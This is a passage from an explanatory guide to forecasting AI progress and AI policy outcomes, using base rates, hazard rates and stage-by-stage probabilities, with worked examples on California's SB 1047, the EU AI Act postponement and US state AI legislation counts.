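Much of the remaining disagreement is about the gap between indicator and target. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organizations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They trace this to different views on whether current approaches will keep scaling, how fast capabilities will improve, and how quickly society will change as a result. Someone who expects AI to automate research, and the faster research to remove the remaining weaknesses, will treat the gap as a delay of a year or two. Others think AI needs new discoveries before it can handle judgment and messy work, and they have no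 trend from which to date those discoveries.

Short-run forecasts of AI progress have so far tended to be too low, which gives some reason to move the panel's date earlier. That record gives little support to any particular year, because nobody has yet been able to score a forecast of general AI.

### When not to average the dates

Averaging dates works well when forecasters expect the same process and disagree only about its speed. The three crossing dates for the working month average to July 2027, the same as the median from the full calculation. Averaging works badly when some forecasters expect AI research to speed itself up soon and others expect decades of slower discoveries. If the two groups' medians are 2028 and 2050, the average is 2039, a year in which neither group thinks arrival is especially likely.

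Averaging the probabilities for each date keeps both possibilities visible. These numbers are invented:

| Arrival by the end of | Fast scenario | Slow scenario | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 50% | 2% | 26% |
| 2030 | 80% | 5% | 43% |
| 2033 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 2040 | 95% | 25% | 60% |
| 2050 | 97% | 50% | 74% |

The pooled median is 2033, but it is sensitive to the scenario weights because little probability lies near it. With 60% of the weight on the fast scenario, the median is 2030, and with 40% it is about 2038. The probability of arrival by 2030 changes much less, from 50% to 35%, so it is better to report that probability, along with the weight on each scenario.

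The weights should also change as time passes. The chance that 2030 ends without general AI is 20% in the fast scenario and 95% in the slow one. If that happens, equal starting weights become 17% for the fast scenario and 83% for the slow one, and the median moves to about 2048. A forecaster who only averaged the dates would still expect 2039.

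## Forecasting policy milestones

Forecasters usually have no trend to extrapolate for a law or treaty, even when there have been earlier votes, because the outcome depends on a few decisions by legislators, presidents or governors. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) reports that US senators rejected a broad proposal to override state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. In June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a narrower version that would leave states free to regulate how people use AI. The 99–1 vote is weak evidence about the new proposal's chances because it was on a broader measure.

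People also react to a bill's progress. Opponents lobby harder as it gets closer to passing, which doesn't happen with a benchmark score, and sponsors amend it to win votes, so success at one stage changes the odds at the next.

Forecasts of when a bill will pass also need to account for the legislative calendar. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven bills from a federal AI package cleared a House committee in July 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Their sponsor hoped for a November hearing on a separate bill with safety rules for the most powerful AI systems, and for a floor vote on a combined bill in December. Any bill that doesn't pass by early January lapses because a new Congress begins. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so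 different people will decide on the next version.

### What a rising count of bills shows

The number of AI bills in US state legislatures has risen steeply. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* counts fewer than 200 in 2023, and MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* gives the figures for 2024 and 2025.

| Year | Bills introduced | Laws enacted | Laws per 100 bills |
|---|---|---|---|
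| 2024 | 634 | 99 | 16 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 144 | 12 |

The number of bills rose by 91% and the number of laws by 45%, so the average bill became less likely to pass. A forecaster who raised the probability of a particular bill passing because there were more bills would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

The rate also varies widely between states. AEI, a think tank, found that New York considered 76 bills in the five most common topic areas in 2025 and passed relatively few, while Texas considered 41 and enacted more than a quarter of them. For a Texas bill, the state's own rate is a much better starting point than the national one.

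It is easier to forecast how many bills will become law than whether a particular bill will, because the total combines many decisions. If each of the 1,208 bills had an independent 12% chance, the number of laws would usually fall within about 11 of the expected 144, even though nobody could say which bills would pass. In practice the chances are not independent, since a federal law overriding state rules, for example, could lower the chances of dozens of bills at once.

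### Base rates and hazard rates

When there is no trend to extrapolate, forecasters usually start with a set of similar past cases, called a reference class, and its base rate, the share of those cases in which the event happened. Joseph Matveyenko, the most accurate forecaster in one of RAND's small tournaments, starts this way, according to RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*.

California Governor Gavin Newsom's decisions on bills are unusually well recorded. *How Many Bills Has Governor Newsom Considered?* (Micheli, 2025) lists his signatures and vetoes for every year. From 2019 to 2023 he vetoed 619 of 4,518 bills (14%), with yearly rates from 8% to 17%.

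A base rate can be precise and still be wrong for a particular bill. Suppose one bill in ten meets powerful opposition, and the governor vetoes half of those and 10% of the rest. The overall veto rate is 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 10% = 14%, the same as Newsom's. His record is therefore compatible with a 50% chance of a veto for a bill that meets powerful opposition. More years of data would not fix this unless someone also sorted the bills by how much opposition they faced.

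Many policy questions ask whether something will happen before a deadline. For these a forecaster can use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate λ is constant, the chance of the event within *t* years is:

1 − e^(−λ*t*)

At 15% a year, the chance within two years is 1 − e^(−0.30), or about 26%. This is less than twice 15% because the event can happen for the first time in the second year only if it didn't happen in the first. The chance is 53% within five years and 78% within ten.

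The simplest estimate of a hazard rate is the number of past events divided by the years of observation. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, said that Congress had passed no major technology regulation since the 1990s apart from a ban on TikTok. Taken literally, that is one law in about 25 years, or 4% a year, which gives an 8% chance of another within two years. One event is so little data that the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 22% a year. Public interest in AI is a good reason to use a rate above 4%.

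Hazard rates also help in interpreting other people's forecasts. In December 2024, the crowd on Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty before 2030, 58% before 2035 and 70% before 2040. These forecasts imply a hazard rate of about 8% a year until 2030, 9% from then until 2035, and 7% for the last five years. The probability rises by less each time mostly because a nearly constant rate applies to a shrinking chance that no treaty has yet been signed, not because the crowd expected diplomacy to lose momentum.

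A constant rate is reasonable for a treaty that could come at any time in the next 15 years, but it describes a bill poorly, because a bill's chance of becoming law is zero in most weeks and large in a few.

### A bill in stages: SB 1047

For a bill already moving through a legislature, a forecaster can multiply the chances of passing each remaining stage. Each chance has to be conditional on the bill having passed the earlier stages.

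Wiener's SB 1047 would have required companies that spend $100 million on training an AI model to test whether it could help people cause critical harm, for example with biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. A forecaster on 14 August 2024 would have known that the state Senate had passed the bill 32–1 in May and that four stages remained.

- The next day the Assembly's appropriations committee would deal with its "suspense file", where bills that cost the state money wait for a decision without debate. California Insider's *California Lawmakers Hold Hundreds of Bills in Suspense Amid Budget Deficit* (2024) reported that the committees had stopped nearly 32% of such bills in May, and ABC10 puts the share in a typical year at about 25%. A 70% chance of getting through allows for a tight budget.
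- On the Assembly floor, open defeats are rare. CBS News' *Using new AI, grieving moms discover California lawmakers killed popular fentanyl bill* found that Democrats, who hold a large majority, had voted "no" less than 1% of the time since 2017. But leaders can let a bill die without a vote, so 95% is a reasonable judgment.
- The Senate would have to accept the Assembly's changes. After a 32–1 vote, 98% seems fair.
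- Newsom had signed 86% of the bills that reached him.

The product is 0.70 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.86, or 56%. Two of these numbers come from records and two from judgment, but the judged numbers are so high that moderate errors in them would barely change the result.

The forecast then changes as the bill passes each stage:

| Date in 2024 | What had happened | Chance of becoming law, from the same numbers |
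|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Senate passed the bill in May | 56% |
| 15 August | Committee let it through | 80% |
| 28 August | Assembly passed it 48–15 | 84% |
| 29 August | Senate accepted the changes | 86% |

Fortune (2024) reported on 29 September that Newsom had vetoed the bill. The forecast had risen at every step until the veto, so extrapolating the rise would have made the error worse.

The committee estimate was sound. Capitol Weekly reports that the Assembly committee held 94 of 315 measures on 15 August, or 30%. The 86% estimate for the governor was weak, and by the end of August there was evidence against it. CalMatters (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill and that eight members of Congress from California had taken the unusual step of urging a veto.

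The 48–15 Assembly vote also gave reason for caution, because 17 of the 80 members did not vote either way. California legislators often oppose a bill quietly by not voting. CalMatters (2024) later calculated that of the 2,403 bills that died in the 2023–24 session, only 25 failed because a majority voted "no".

Forecasters argued at the time about how far to move from the base rate. In the forum discussion *Why do people think there’s a ~50% chance that Newsom will veto*, someone asked why a prediction market was near 50% when governors veto about 15% of bills. One reply put the chance of a veto at 80% and another at 60%. The reasons given were that the bill was far outside the usual range, that the senior Democrat Nancy Pelosi had opposed it, and that Newsom's national ambitions gave him more reason than state legislators to avoid offending her or the technology industry. One participant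 counted seven Democratic "no" votes, whereas the usual rate of less than 1% would imply fewer than one from all the Democrats in both chambers.

One person fairly asked for evidence that controversial bills have a higher veto rate, and nobody had a count. The missing count did not justify staying at 15%. Raising the chance of a veto from 14% to 50% requires evidence about six times as likely if a veto is coming as if it isn't, and raising it to 77% requires evidence about 21 times as likely. Public opposition from several members of the governor's own party could plausibly justify the move to 50%, but the move to 77% needs more information about Newsom himself.

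By 20 September, traders on the play-money market *Which action will Governor Newsom take regarding SB 1047?* put the chance of a veto at 77%, of a signature at 17%, and of the bill becoming law without his signature at 6%. Traders on two related questions listed with it put the chance of the bill becoming law at 23% and 26%.

The bill did not become law, so an 86% forecast that it would has a Brier score of 0.74, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast and 0.05 for a 23% forecast. For this bill, past records were useful for predicting the routine stages, where hundreds of bills get similar treatment, while people's judgment was better for predicting a single politician's decision on an unusual bill. One bill is not enough evidence that markets generally beat base rates on such questions.

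### How accurately people and models predict laws

*Predicting and Understanding Law-Making with Word Vectors and an Ensemble Model* (Nay, 2016) is the largest test of a statistical model. Nay forecast the fate of 68,863 bills introduced in the US Congress from 2001 to 2015, of which about 4% became law. In a rolling backtest, he trained the models for each two-year Congress only on earlier ones. Some models used the text of the bill, and some used its context, such as the number of cosponsors and whether the sponsor belonged to the majority party. The baseline forecast for each bill was the past enactment rate of the chamber where it started. The table gives Brier scores.

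| Information used | First version of the bill | Latest version of the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Title | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| Full text | 0.035 | 0.027 |
| Context | 0.031 | 0.028 |
| Text, title and context | 0.029 | 0.021 |

All these scores look excellent because nearly every bill fails. Predicting with certainty that every bill will fail would score about 0.036 and be right 96% of the time, so it is more useful to compare the models with the base rate. For forecasts made when a bill was introduced, the best model's score was 17% lower than the base rate's. Using only the full text gave no improvement over the base rate, and using only the title did worse.

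With the latest version of each bill's text, the best model scored 40% lower than the baseline. Part of this improvement comes from knowing that the bill had advanced. Nay notes that 87% of texts never changed after introduction because the bills got no further. A revised text is therefore a sign of progress, and the last revision may come shortly before enactment. For this reason, a forecaster can't use the 0.021 to judge how well the model would do at a fixed time before the outcome.

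A bill's subject can also change. The Affordable Care Act began as a short bill on housing tax changes for members of the armed forces and had grown to 906 pages shortly before enactment. A question about whether "this bill" will pass can therefore have a different answer from one about whether its policy will become law.

The best evidence on human forecasters comes from the intelligence-sponsored tournaments described earlier, where team polls scored about 0.2 or lower. On another set of questions from those tournaments, always forecasting the base rate of 19% would have scored about 0.31 on the same scale. The comparison is rough because the question sets differ, but it suggests that the teams did much better than a base rate alone.

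That advantage may be smaller on AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* says the tournaments' organizers favoured questions that were easy to write and settle, which made the questions less relevant to policy. They also asked many questions over a short period. A question about whether a government will regulate AI effectively within five years is hard to settle.

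Nobody seems to have published a scored record of forecasts on AI policy as a separate group, whether from Metaculus, the real-money markets Kalshi and Polymarket, or an expert panel. Open Philanthropy (2023) analysed Metaculus's accuracy on 69 resolved AI questions by category, crowd size and horizon, but any policy subset would be small. The archive of the now-closed RAND Forecasting Initiative contains the crowd's forecasts on 298 scored questions about geopolitics, technology and policy. A researcher could pick out the AI policy questions and score them.

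A few individual results are available:

- In RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates or authorizes*, the crowd's final forecast was a 1% chance of such an AI law before 2026. None passed.
- On Good Judgment Open (2023), a public forecasting site, 40 people ended at a 16% chance that the EU would publish its AI Act in its official journal before 25 May 2024. It did not.
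- On Schoenegger (2021), in *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, a Metaculus question, the final community forecast was 30 May 2024. The Act passed on 21 May.

These results are good, but they were easy to achieve because each forecast was made shortly before the question closed. A 1% chance in the last days of December mostly reflects how little time was left. Measuring skill would require comparing the forecasts made six or twelve months before each deadline.

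The answers in these examples also depended on how the questions were worded. The EU passed the AI Act four days before the Good Judgment Open deadline, but the correct answer was "no" because the Act was published after the deadline. The RAND question required binding rules that explicitly named AI. Both houses of Congress had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing AI-generated intimate images of people without their consent, but the question's writers had judged in advance that it regulated content rather than AI systems.

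### When a date in law moves

A policy forecast can fail even when it relies on a start date already set in law, as the EU's AI Act shows. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. These duties cover AI used in areas such as recruitment, education and access to essential services. Companies were preparing for that date while the technical standards they needed were arriving slowly.

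The European Commission proposed a postponement on 19 November 2025. According to Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026), negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026, Parliament endorsed it on 16 June and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The change was published on 24 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

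According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, duties for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

In November 2025, a forecaster had to estimate whether the EU would change the law and whether it would do so in time. The original AI Act was a misleading guide to how long the change would take. It passed 37 months after the Commission proposed it in April 2021, while the postponement took just over seven months from proposal to Council adoption. A short amendment with a deadline known to all sides belongs in a different reference class from a large new law. By May 2026, with a deal agreed, most of the remaining risk was that the paperwork would not be finished in time.

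As with general AI, averaging the possible dates would have been a mistake. With a 60% chance of December 2027 and a 40% chance of August 2026, the average falls in May 2027, which no one had proposed. The new dates need probabilities too, since the EU could move them again.

The question also has to define what counts as a change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes in the same package, including new categories of banned AI and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. A prediction that the EU would "weaken the AI Act" could be judged right or wrong with equal justification.

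### Policy quantities that do have trends

Some policy questions ask about a total or a level, and there a trend can help. The number of state AI laws is one example, though even this series needs care. Tech Policy Press (2026) counts 159 AI laws in 2025, more than MultiState's 144, so a forecaster should not join readings from one tracker to readings from the other. It had counted 109 by 1 July 2026, compared with 121 on the same date a year earlier. Three simple rules give very different forecasts for all of 2026:

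| Rule | AI laws in 2026, on Tech Policy Press's count |
|---|---|
| Repeat the 45% growth MultiState found from 2024 to 2025 | 231 |
| No change from 2025 | 159 |
| Scale 2025's total by the first half of 2026 | 143 |

The half-year figures make 231 very unlikely, but they don't show that interest in regulating AI has faded. Texas and three other states hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which would partly explain a dip in 2026. Comparing even years only with other even years would remove this effect, but AI legislation is too recent to allow many such comparisons.

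Opinion series behave more like the election polls discussed earlier, so averaging is often better than extrapolating. Even a clear trend in opinion predicts poorly when a law will pass. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll in November 2026 said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Lau and colleagues nevertheless say it is unclear what form any response in Congress would take, with some incoming committee leaders lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their own powers.

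Budgets often change little from year to year, so last year's figure is a good baseline for an established agency, but not for a new programme. The House proposal of June 2026 would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a Commerce Department office, $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That funding depends on the bill passing, so past budget trends cannot predict when it will arrive.

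Extrapolation is most useful when a law ties a duty to a measured threshold. The same proposal would apply its strictest rules to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company with $100 million in revenue that doubles every year would reach that threshold in 2.3 years. If there is an 80% chance that it does so within three years, and a 20% chance that the rule is in force by then, the chance of both is 16%, assuming the two are independent. The revenue trend helps estimate only the 80%, while the 20% has to come from base rates, stages and judgment. Legislators could also change the $500 million figure before the final vote.
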